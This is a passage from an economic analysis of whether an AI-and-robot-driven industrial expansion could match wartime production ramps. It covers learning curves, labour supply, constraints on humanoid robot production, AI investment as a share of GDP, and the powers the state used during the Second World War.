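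Evolutionary operation, a method halfway between the two, might suit AI especially well. Engineers make deliberate changes small enough that the output remains good, measure the results and keep going in whichever direction helps. Factories seldom used the method, but it later became common among internet companies such as Amazon and Google, which use it to tune their web pages. AI that controlled thousands of machines could run such tests on all of them without giving up production.

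Sharing lessons between plants is hard. The steel-wire maker Bekaert ran one production line as a learning laboratory, and the line's productivity rose with the number of improvement projects it completed. Three other lines tried to copy the approach and struggled. Chip makers also lose some of their knowledge when they move a process to another plant, because some of what they learned is specific to the plant where they developed the process.

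AI would remove one cause of such failures, since every plant could run the same system with the same records. Differences in water, air, machines and suppliers would remain, unless the plants were as alike as Intel's. The benefit would also be smaller if the plants opened together, as they tend to in a crash programme. A plant that opens after nine others can avoid every mistake they made, while ten plants that open on the same day make their first mistakes together, though they can then share the work of fixing them.

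### Tesla's Model 3

Automation can also lengthen the learning period. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, on lines with far more robots than most car plants used. It made 260 in the third quarter of that year and 2,425 in the fourth, according to its production reports. It first made 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late. By then it had removed a complicated network of conveyors, given some of the work back to people and set up an extra assembly line in a large tent. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake and that he had underrated humans.

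General Motors had a similar experience in the 1980s at a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, that it planned to run without people. According to The Economist, the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the factory.

In both cases the machines were hard to change. A supervisor can move a worker to another task in minutes, but moving a fixed robot may mean new tooling, new software and days of testing. A ramp-up consists largely of such changes. General-purpose robots directed by capable AI would be closer to Tesla's workers than to its conveyors in how easily they could be reassigned, so the Model 3 ramp is weak evidence against them. It is stronger evidence about the years before such robots exist, when a company in a hurry might automate with whatever machines are available.

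Tesla's target was very ambitious, and automation was not its only problem. Despite the delay, quarterly output rose from 260 cars to 53,239 within a year, a 205-fold increase, largely because it started so low.

### One shift or a steeper curve?

Forethought uses learning curves to estimate how much an industrial explosion would accelerate. By its figures, production must double 1 to 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware industries and 2 to 10 times in energy. For the whole economy, it must double about 3 times, close to what a 20 per cent saving per doubling implies. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. These curves come from industries that people ran, and discussion of the estimate focused on how superintelligence would change them.

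If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from every unit, each unit would count as ten:

hours = first-unit hours × (10n)^(−b)

With b = 0.322, this lowers the hours by 52 per cent at every point on the curve. The plant reaches any given level of efficiency after a tenth as many units, but each further doubling of cumulative output still saves 20 per cent. A larger b would make the curve steeper and save more at every doubling, so its advantage would keep growing. Simulation before start-up adds a fixed amount of experience, which helps a great deal at first but hardly at all once the plant has built many units.

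The table compares the three, assuming the first unit takes 100 hours under human management. The head start is equivalent to having already built 99 units, and the steeper curve cuts the hours per unit by 30 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output.

| Unit | Human curve | Head start from simulation | Ten times the learning per unit | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 22.7 | 47.7 | 100 |
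| 10th | 47.7 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| 100th | 22.7 | 18.2 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,000th | 10.8 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000th | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The main objection to a permanently steeper curve is that it implies that AI's advantage over humans keeps growing. In the table, humans would need about 40 units to match what AI learned from 10, but 62,000 to match what it learned from 1,000. It is not obvious why AI's advantage per unit should rise from fourfold to 62-fold just because production continues.

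AI might shorten the learning period because understanding can overcome limits of trial and error. A builder who doesn't know mechanics might need hundreds of collapsed bridges to find a design that an engineer can calculate before starting. People may also reach a plateau where the remaining problems are too complicated for them, while a more capable system keeps improving. Their learning curve would flatten and the gap would widen, even if the AI's curve were never steeper than theirs had been. A series of separate breakthroughs, each shifting the curve once, would produce a similar pattern. We can't settle this from wartime records, because human managers ran every plant in them.

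In the early years of an industrial explosion, it matters less than it seems whether AI learns more from each unit or follows a steeper learning curve. Suppose the first doubling of the number of robots takes a year on the human curve, experience doubles along with the robots, and the time per doubling falls in line with cost. Ten doublings then take 54 months on the human curve, 26 months if AI learns ten times as much per unit, and 39 months on the steeper curve, which does not shorten the slow first doubling. After those ten doublings, the next would take 10 days on the steeper curve, compared with 19 if AI learns ten times as much per unit. But construction lags and the supply of materials would almost certainly prevent doublings that short. Within the range where learning is likely to set the pace, a single large shift at the start would shorten the ramp more.

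## What changes if workers can be manufactured?

Practice made each aircraft worker more productive, but the industry also needed far more workers. Levenson put its workforce at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. Between January 1941 and November 1943, the number of workers at airframe makers and their subcontractors rose 7.3-fold, while the weight of aircraft each worker produced per month rose 3.3-fold. Output therefore rose 24-fold, with recruitment contributing more than productivity.

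The United States could recruit that quickly because so many people were out of work at the start. The national figures below come from *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of the official history of the war administration, and the shipyard figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*.

| | 1940 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | about 9 million (July) | 780,000 (September) |
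| Women in the labour force | 13.8 million (July) | 18.7 million (July) |
| Average factory working week | 37.3 hours (May) | 45.3 hours (May) |
| Shipyard workers | 168,000 (June) | 1,723,000 (December) |

Airframe manufacturers were reluctant to hire women at first, and in January 1942 only 5.5 per cent of workers in their plants were women. The plants then split skilled jobs into simpler ones that required little training, and by November 1943 the share was almost 40 per cent. They also added shifts. Before the war, an aircraft plant typically used its buildings and machines for about 60 hours a week. By the end of 1942, the median airframe plant ran for the equivalent of 87 fully staffed hours a week.

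By the autumn of 1943, nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Door-to-door recruiting found hardly anybody, and the armed forces were still taking about 400,000 people a month. Workers also kept leaving, so to gain 1,000 workers, the main aircraft plants had to hire 1,500 in 1941 and 2,100 in 1942. By June 1943, Boeing's Seattle plant had employed 250,000 people since June 1940, but only 39,000 worked there. That year, TIME's *U.S. At War* reported that production of Flying Fortress bombers was lagging because Boeing needed 9,000 more workers there immediately.

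### What the shortages cost

TIME's *MANPOWER*, also from 1943, reported that the West Coast labour shortage was slowly forcing down national goals for aircraft production and threatened to wreck those for 1944. The official history concluded that labour shortages had cost little war production. The history is more convincing because the 1943 forecasts were badly wrong. In July, officials expected munitions industries to need another 1.7 million workers by January. Employment peaked in November at only 300,000 above the July level, and by January it had returned to that level. Employers had overstated their needs, some had been hoarding workers, and the government probably cut some contracts that the forecast had counted on.

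Aircraft and ship output kept rising as the workforce shrank. Between November 1943 and May 1944, airframe makers and their subcontractors lost 10 per cent of their workers but delivered 24 per cent more aircraft by weight. Shipyard employment fell by 16 per cent during 1944, yet the yards delivered about 30 per cent more naval tonnage than in 1943 and slightly more merchant ships. Low-paid industries suffered most, including textile mills, which lost workers until the end of the war, though the lost output was mostly civilian cloth.

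Labour shortages therefore explain little of the slowdown in aircraft production after 1942. They would have mattered much more in a longer war, because a second 20-fold increase in the aircraft workforce would have required about 42 million people, roughly a third of the American population.

### How many robots are there?

A country that could manufacture workers would not run out of them in this way, because each new factory could help build its own staff. But people would have to build the first few million robots, and the world makes very few that could take over a factory worker's job. Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025 as follows.

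| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has grown quickly since then. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). More than 16,000 of those came in the third quarter, matching the total for all of 2025. Shipments averaged about 11,000 per quarter in the first half of the year, so the third-quarter figure implies a doubling time of roughly eight months. Quarterly shipments are erratic, but this is close to Denain and Rivière's forecast that growth in humanoid production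 would slow to a nine-month doubling time by the end of 2027.

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, 22,000 from another, Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Another Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The three research firms' lower figures are probably safer, since robot start-ups have a motive to inflate their sales. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues give that warning about Chinese robot statistics in general in *Is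 China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (2026).

Shipment figures also overstate how much labour the robots supply. Grant-Chapman and colleagues found that many advertised uses need a person to control the robot remotely, so the robot lets someone work from elsewhere but doesn't replace them. Even if each of the 38,000 humanoids did the work of three people, together they would do the work of 114,000, about a twentieth of the wartime aircraft workforce. Industrial robots currently do far more work than humanoids. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined, but each typically performs a narrow range of tasks.

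### Factories and gearboxes

If demand for robots rose suddenly, output could not grow much faster than its current trend until new factories opened. Opening a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, though Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars 8 months after construction began. New plants in the West take two years or more, but companies there can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Conversion was the preferred method in wartime, but it would save less time in China, where companies now make nearly all humanoid robots, than in the West.

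The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and 2 million of another type, called cycloidal. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière use as their standard needs six of the first and four of the second:

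3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The true limit is lower, because this figure assumes that robot makers get every reducer, leaving none for other machines. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short next, at 1.25 million humanoids a year, while there would be enough servo motors for 4.5 million. Supplies of cameras, batteries and bearings are so large that demand from robot makers would hardly affect them.

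Humanoid production ran at about 64,000 a year in the third quarter, three doublings below the reducer limit. If it keeps doubling every eight months, it will reach that limit in about two years. But Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers need micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms, so new suppliers can enter the market more easily than in chipmaking.

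Because of these two limits, Denain and Rivière forecast fewer humanoids for 2030 than the historical cases suggest, with 10 million a year at the upper end of what they call plausible. If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. For quadrupeds, 2 to 5 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 20 million would use nearly the entire supply of reducers. Drones need fewer special parts and no purpose-built factories, so 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable.

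### Staffing ten million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière also estimate how many people it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year. They start from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory, and assume that it will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. At the same output per square foot, making 10 million would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 large Tesla plants. Building those plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The total of 80,000 to 160,000 is less than a tenth of the American aircraft workforce in 1943.

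The estimate for running the plants may be much too low, since it uses staffing ratios from battery and car factories. The plan for RoboFab is to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people, though Denain and Rivière point out that this ignores economies of scale. Their staffing estimate also omits suppliers. Wartime aircraft suppliers and subcontractors employed about one worker for every two in final assembly, and a robot made largely from purchased motors and gearboxes could need a higher proportion of supplier workers.

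Even if the true total were 1.6 million workers, ten times the upper estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take fewer people worldwide than the United States employed making aircraft. A shortage of workers would therefore probably not limit the first years of a robot ramp, although a shortage of particular skills, such as installing and calibrating precision machines, might.

The first robots would therefore do less for robot production than one might expect. A company that put its first 100,000 humanoids to work on its own assembly lines would save wages and might find it easier to run at night. It would still have to wait for new buildings and reducers, unless the robots could also speed up construction and gear-making. Todd made a similar point when readers discussed his estimate, saying that companies can hire plenty of people at first, so a robot workforce matters more later.

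Making a billion humanoids a year would take 4 to 12 million people to run the plants at the car and battery ratios, or about 80 million at RoboFab's. A robot industry that relied on human workers would begin to run short of them somewhere between ten million and a billion robots a year.

### How good the robots have to be

By then, robots could fill the gap only if they did more work than it took to make and maintain them. Suppose that one robot, including its parts and its share of a new factory, takes 2,000 hours of work at human speed, and that every robot works on making more robots. Then:

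robots added per robot each year = (hours worked × speed) ÷ 2,000 − 1 ÷ lifespan in years

Speed is relative to a person's, and time spent on charging, breakdowns or repairing other robots does not count as hours worked.

| Speed | Hours a day | Lifespan | Built per robot each year | Worn out | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 20 | 3 years | 3.65 | 0.33 | +3.3 |
| Half | 20 | 3 years | 1.83 | 0.33 | +1.5 |
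| Half | 20 | 1 year | 1.83 | 1.00 | +0.8 |
| Half | 10 | 3 years | 0.91 | 0.33 | +0.6 |
| Half | 10 | 1 year | 0.91 | 1.00 | −0.1 |

The 2,000 hours are only an illustration, and shortages of machines and materials would keep actual growth well below the higher figures, but the table shows how the conditions interact. One commenter on Todd's estimate argued that a robot could wear out after a year, take twice as long over some tasks and need frequent charging, and still be good enough for factory and construction work. In this example, such a robot is good enough if it works 20 hours a day, but at 10 hours a day it wears out before it has replaced itself.

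Another commenter thought Todd had left out maintenance. The commenter said that flights to Monterrey, a factory city in Mexico, are full of technicians going to service automated machinery, and that fixing a robot's failed motor or touch sensor may mean paying for two specialists' flights, hotels and wages. Todd replied that he had assumed an average life of only three years, so the robots should not need much maintenance, and that robot repair shops would become as common as garages. He guessed that a car's yearly maintenance costs less than 10 per cent of its price.

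The commenter answered that cars stand idle most of the time. An average American drives 45,000 miles in three years, but a car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million in that time. That is 22 times the use, which would raise the 10 per cent figure to 220 per cent.

Those repairs would be affordable, because the robot would also do far more work. For a $10,000 robot, they would cost $22,000 a year, or about $3 for each of its 7,300 working hours. Adding the purchase price brings the total to about $3.50 an hour, far below an American labourer's pay. The effect on growth would be more serious. If a year's repairs used as much work and material as 2.2 new robots, growth in the table's first row would fall from 3.3 robots per robot to 1.1. The car comparison probably overstates the problem, since manufacturers design family cars for light use and could choose sturdier parts for a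 robot that works all day.

Better evidence may come from China. Cheung's *The Deployment Gap* describes a government programme, launched in June 2026, to build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoid robots by the end of the year. Provincial governments and state-owned companies must assess whether the robots improve productivity and reliability in real workplaces.

Greater dexterity would let robots do more of the work, but it requires more scarce parts. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most makers chose hands that complex, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and current supply would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year. Simple grippers may be better early on, since warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and robots with simple hands and good software have already done precise work.

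### When wartime labour stops being a guide

The wartime record remains a good guide to whether labour will limit growth until production reaches roughly 10 million humanoids a year. The aircraft industry hired two million people in under four years, which is probably more than robot makers would need to reach that output. Labour shortages did not limit the industry's fastest growth, in 1941 and 1942, and would not limit the early robot ramp either. Forecasters therefore have no reason to raise the wartime growth rate for this stage just because robots are themselves workers.

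Beyond that point, the comparison depends on how well the robots work. If each could do one person's job, a single year's output of 10 million could staff a twelvefold expansion of production, even at RoboFab's ratio. The labour supply would then grow with the factories, and the exhausted labour reserves of 1943 would no longer be a useful precedent. On Denain and Rivière's figures, that could happen around 2030 at the earliest. But if the robots wear out before they do enough work to replace themselves, or can't do the jobs at suppliers and mines, industry will still depend on recruiting people.

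## Could competition over AI produce wartime urgency and spending?

In 1944 the United States spent about 40 per cent of its GDP on the war, up from less than 2 per cent in 1939. Aircraft makers could hire hundreds of thousands of workers and order machine tools well in advance because the government was paying. Even if robots eventually end the shortage of workers, somebody will still have to pay for the factories.

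Private investors have never come close to the wartime share. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House chapter by the president's economic advisers, reports that American railway investment peaked at 2.6 per cent of GDP in 1854. Investment in British railways briefly reached about 7 per cent of national income in 1847, just before the boom collapsed. The American government's most famous crash programmes, the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb and the Apollo moon programme, each peaked at about 0.4 per cent of GDP.

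### AI spending on the same scale

AI investment in 2026 comes to between 1 and 3 per cent of GDP, depending on what one counts. Company plans give the higher figures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX and gets as much as $828 billion of capital spending for the year. American GDP was running at about $30.5 trillion a year in mid-2025, going by CEIC's *United States Nominal GDP*. Growth of around 5 per cent since then would make it roughly $32 trillion:

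828 ÷ 32,000 = 2.6 per cent

That figure is too high for AI alone. It includes SpaceX's rockets, Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that AI spending is hard to separate out, since such totals cover land and buildings as well as servers and networks.

Official statistics leave out the foreign sites. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that American businesses spent 2.5 per cent of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings in the third quarter. Some of that is ordinary office equipment, so the increase of 1.2 points over the 2009 to 2024 average of 1.3 per cent is a better estimate for AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a similar method and estimates 0.8 per cent for the first quarter. Epoch AI, which published that estimate,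 warns that it would be too low if companies were cutting back on other computers to pay for AI.

| Spending | What it includes | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1944 | All military spending | about 40% |
| Aircraft, 1944 | Military aircraft, engines and parts | nearly 8% |
| Railways, 1854 | Railway investment | 2.6% |
| Manhattan Project and Apollo, peak years | Federal spending on each project | about 0.4% each |
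| Five companies, 2026 | All capital spending, worldwide | up to 2.6% |
| AI, third quarter of 2026 | US computing and data-centre investment above its earlier average | 1.2% |

Even by the broadest measure, AI's share is about a fifteenth of the wartime share, and a third of the share aircraft took in 1944. But Klein calculates that six listed companies, the five above plus Oracle, have raised their quarterly capital spending sevenfold since the end of 2022. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that data centres and their power supply will take an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, more than any earlier American infrastructure boom.

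Getting from there to a wartime share of GDP would take much longer than it did in the 1940s. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a blog that tracks company spending, thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, up 37 per cent from about $730 billion in 2026. If that growth continued, and GDP kept growing at 5 or 6 per cent in current dollars, AI's share would reach 40 per cent in about ten years, compared with five during the war.

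### What urgency did besides raise money

Wartime manufacturers knew they had a buyer. The government financed many of the plants and ordered aircraft well in advance, so companies could expand without risking ruin if the war ended early.

Large technology companies can reproduce part of this. According to Fitzgerald, Google had promised $924 billion of future purchases as of the end of September, more than four times its capital spending for 2026. Developers can also borrow against long leases from tenants with excellent credit. Meta is putting up only 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings once they open. But these contracts are only as safe as the companies that sign them, and they mostly cover computing, so a gearbox maker deciding whether to build a plant for humanoid robots has no such buyer.

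The wartime government also accepted a lot of waste. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work. Companies can accept waste too, as long as shareholders let them. Amazon's management told investors that spreading its spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the company would then miss the opportunity. Meta admits that its Muse models use a lot of computing power in the near term, and is relying on a more than tenfold improvement in efficiency within a year to make them profitable.

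Greater investment would not bring back the wartime tolerance for accidents. In February 1943 a B-29 prototype caught fire on a test flight and crashed into a Seattle meat-packing plant, killing about 30 people, but the Army kept the programme going. A robot company whose prototype killed 30 bystanders today would face lawsuits and probably a ban on further tests.

Of the wartime conditions, the squeeze on consumers is the hardest for private investors to reproduce, because a company that wants more copper or electricity has to outbid everyone else for it. Between 1939 and 1944, consumer spending fell from over 70 per cent of American GDP to about half. Households saved roughly a quarter of their after-tax income in the later war years, partly because there were no new cars to buy. In October 2026, American households saved 4.1 per cent (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in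 third quarter*).

The wartime shift in spending was also easier than its size suggests, because the economy nearly doubled and the government took most of the increase, so people still consumed slightly more than before. In 2026 the United States has no comparable reserve of idle workers and plants. If it moved another 37 per cent of GDP into AI within a year or two, and took all of it from public and private consumption, that consumption would fall by almost half.

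### Why a race might supply the urgency

The White House already describes AI as a race and quotes President Trump's promise that "America is going to win it". It also asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, like the one in which the first countries to industrialize pulled away from the rest of the world.

The argument for wartime spending depends on compounding. If two equal countries grow at the same rate but one starts two years earlier, that country's lead is larger when output doubles faster. The last three rows use doubling times from Binder's model.

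| Doubling time | Stage | Lead from a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Today's economy | 1.07 times |
| 4.3 years | First doubling after full automation | 1.4 times |
| 2.3 years | Second doubling | 1.8 times |
| 1.2 years | Ideal mix of industries | 3.2 times |

A government can tolerate being 7 per cent behind, but it would find it much harder to accept a rival with three times its industry. In a podcast, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. They also ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent a year, it would overtake all the others combined in about 20 months.

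Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to general AI but still expand their industry fastest. Such states can hold down consumption more easily, which would be an advantage if growth depended on reinvesting most of what a country makes.

Wartime spending would be hard to justify early on because the lead grows slowly at first. A government would have to demand the largest sacrifices when it had the least to show for them, and voters would have to give up consumption based on a forecast that a rival would be far ahead in eight years.

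Countries might fear a rival's AI before they fear its factories. Astral Codex Ten compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly, because whoever gets it first could win any conflict. But that fear would not necessarily lead countries to build more. A country about to lose might attack its rival's data centres, or the two might agree to develop AI jointly.

Profit could provide urgency without government involvement. Pay for work makes up about half of American GDP, or $16 trillion a year. If AI and robots took over a tenth of that work at half the cost, they would save $0.8 trillion a year, about as much as the five companies are spending in 2026. If they took over all of it, they would save $8 trillion a year, and demand for robots could then exceed any wartime order.

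Rivalry between companies can push spending higher still. Suppose four companies each have an equal chance of winning a market worth $4 trillion. Each could justify spending up to $1 trillion, so together they might spend the full value of a market that only one can win. Van Nieuwerburgh cites recent work on the AI investment race finding that competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investments, even when the outcome is very uncertain.

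Investors would need to expect far larger profits to spend at wartime levels. Forty per cent of GDP is about $13 trillion a year, or $51 trillion over four years. Klein puts the combined market value of the six companies at $13.6 trillion, which would cover about one year. Investors might pay that much for machines that could do nearly all human work, but they would also have to expect to keep the profits. If many companies sold similar robots, competition would force them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

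Present spending implies more modest expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter estimate that the investment projected through 2027 corresponds to a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be a huge success for the industry, but far short of an economy that doubles every year.

### Rivalry without an attack

The day after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, Congress declared war with a single vote against. Nothing in the competition over AI has united the public like that. The Cold War is a closer precedent, since it was a long rivalry in which neither superpower attacked the other directly. The United States spent around 9 or 10 per cent of GDP on its military in the late 1950s. It spent 0.4 per cent on the race to the moon, which was more purely about technology.

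If AI became as frightening as Soviet missiles were, a reasonable guess is that a rich democracy might spend 10 per cent of GDP on it without being attacked. That would be nearly four times what the five companies plan to spend in 2026.

Governments have not tried anything like wartime mobilization for AI. The policies in the White House chapter are tax relief, lighter regulation and research funding, and the chapter largely leaves general AI out of its analysis. It cites an estimate of $56 billion for China's public spending on AI in 2025, about 0.3 per cent of Chinese GDP. So far the race is mainly between companies, which depend on investors who can change their minds.

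### Can investors and companies still stop?

The companies' dependence on outside funding is growing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026. An earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that outsiders will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for the companies' additional computing between 2025 and 2028. Wachter and Wachter warn that the biggest spenders risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment, a risk no wartime ministry faced.

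Investors became nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of the spending plans and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The Next Web reported a 5.5 per cent fall in the broader Nasdaq Composite on 5 November. By the end of November, an index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value in two months, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

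The four largest spenders barely changed their investment plans between July and October, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and several companies said they would spend considerably more in 2027. They said this before the worst of November's share-price falls, so we can't infer from it how companies would respond to a long slump. The wartime equivalent of a share-price fall would have been Congress refusing to pay, which it never did.

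Companies can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Such restraint by a leading competitor would have been strange in a war for survival. Its effect is probably tiny, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic also still plans to expand physically, and says in its share offering documents, which Klein quotes, that it expects its capital spending to "increase significantly".

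Government agreements have been similarly mild. Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

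None of these steps limits how many data centres, power stations or robot factories anyone may build. They are evidence that governments and companies don't yet see themselves as fighting for survival, but weaker evidence that governments and companies would hold back if they did. Talks could matter more later, because a country that could verify its rival's restraint would have less reason to sacrifice its own consumption.

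### What a wartime share would buy

More money buys more machines only if somebody can make them. Suppose spending on AI equipment is multiplied by M, and each 1 per cent rise in price leads suppliers to produce e per cent more. Then:

increase in quantity = M^(e ÷ (1 + e))

The rest of the money goes on higher prices. The table compares a Cold War share of 10 per cent of GDP, which is about four times present spending, with a wartime share, which is about 15 times present spending.

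| How supply responds | e | Quantity, with 4 times the money | Quantity, with 15 times the money | Price, with 15 times the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15 |
| Slowly | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| In proportion to price | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Easily | 3 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

Over a year or so, the upper rows are probably closer to the truth. Klein describes a tight supply of AI chips and memory, with most of the extra spending going to six companies that make the equipment inside data centres. Higher prices pay for new capacity, and Klein finds that investment further up the supply chain is rising, so supply should respond better over several years. Until then, a sudden wartime budget might buy two to four times as much equipment, not 15 times as much. Wartime governments could hold prices down with price controls and by allocating materials, which private buyers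 can't do.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that AI data centres cost $41 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a wartime share of GDP would buy about 310 gigawatts a year. If prices rose 3.9-fold, it would buy about 80.

Once robots could do all the work, supply would respond much better to extra money, but only up to a limit. Binder's model of the transition shows how the share of output a country reinvests affects the growth of its energy supply. These figures assume emergency working hours and a half-year construction lag.

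| Share of output reinvested | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 70% or more | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Raising reinvestment from 30 to 50 per cent brings the first doubling forward by a year. Going from 50 to 70 per cent saves only another two or three months, and Binder finds that reinvesting more than about 70 per cent adds no speed. By then the industries that make machinery and metals are expanding as fast as their own equipment allows.

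Americans currently invest about a fifth of their output. If they put a wartime 40 per cent into productive capital on top of that, they would invest about 60 per cent and grow nearly as fast as Binder's model allows. They might not have to cut consumption to do it. In the model, if people keep consuming what they consume today, the growth of the automated economy raises the reinvested share above 60 per cent within two years. They would give up only the increase in consumption, much as American consumers did during the war.

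## How much did state coercion speed wartime ramps, and what does peacetime law change?

American factories made nearly 3.8 million cars in 1941 but only 139 in 1943, because the government ended civilian car production in February 1942 and the plants, steel and workers shifted to weapons. Companies competing to build robots might raise some of the money a wartime government had, but they can't forbid other companies to make cars.

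### The wartime powers

Most of these powers came from two laws, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the president reorganise the executive branch and gave him wide freedom to sign and pay for contracts. The Second, in March 1942, widened the military's power to take private property. It also let the government put its own orders ahead of all private ones, make companies accept them, allocate materials and factories, and audit contractors' books.

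The War Production Board used the allocation power to ration metals and to issue limitation orders, which capped or banned particular civilian goods. In 1941 the car makers took military orders but kept most of their car lines running, because a company that stopped making cars on its own would have lost customers to its competitors. The car ban removed that risk by applying to every company. Solving the problem with money alone would have been expensive.

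Converted plants employed 58 per cent of the workers in Moore's metalworking figures for April 1943, so such bans account for at most that share. Their share was smaller than that, since some plants converted because war work paid well or because they could no longer get materials.

The September 1940 law that introduced the peacetime draft also made compulsory orders legal and let the government take over plants that refused military work. Officials seldom had to use compulsory orders. They seized plants more often, taking over several dozen during the war, mostly because of labour disputes. In June 1941 troops took over North American Aviation's striking plant in California, and production resumed within days. Seizure worked less well against bad management. The Navy took control of Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because it was far behind schedule, but Brewster delivered only 735 Corsair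 fighters before the Navy cancelled its contract in 1944. Goodyear, which built the same aircraft, delivered about 4,000.

Price and wage ceilings did less for output. They made the war cheaper and gave companies less reason to hold back goods in hope of higher prices. But they also made it harder for short-handed plants to attract workers by raising pay.

### Compulsion or payment?

Companies had good reasons to sign contracts without being forced. The government built factories and leased them to contractors, often through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency. John Snyder, who helped run the agency, recalled that it advanced over $11 billion for plants, about a tenth of American GDP in 1940 (*When the Government Owned Factories*, American Affairs). The money built 15 or 20 aircraft plants and all the synthetic rubber and magnesium plants.

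Many contracts also removed the risk of losing money. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, a company that expected to spend $100 million might receive its costs plus a fee of $6 million. If costs rose to $130 million, it received $136 million. Companies that built their own plants could deduct the whole cost from taxable profits within five years. The excess-profits tax reached 90 per cent in 1942, so a company with enough profit subject to it could spend $10 million on a plant and save $9 million in tax.

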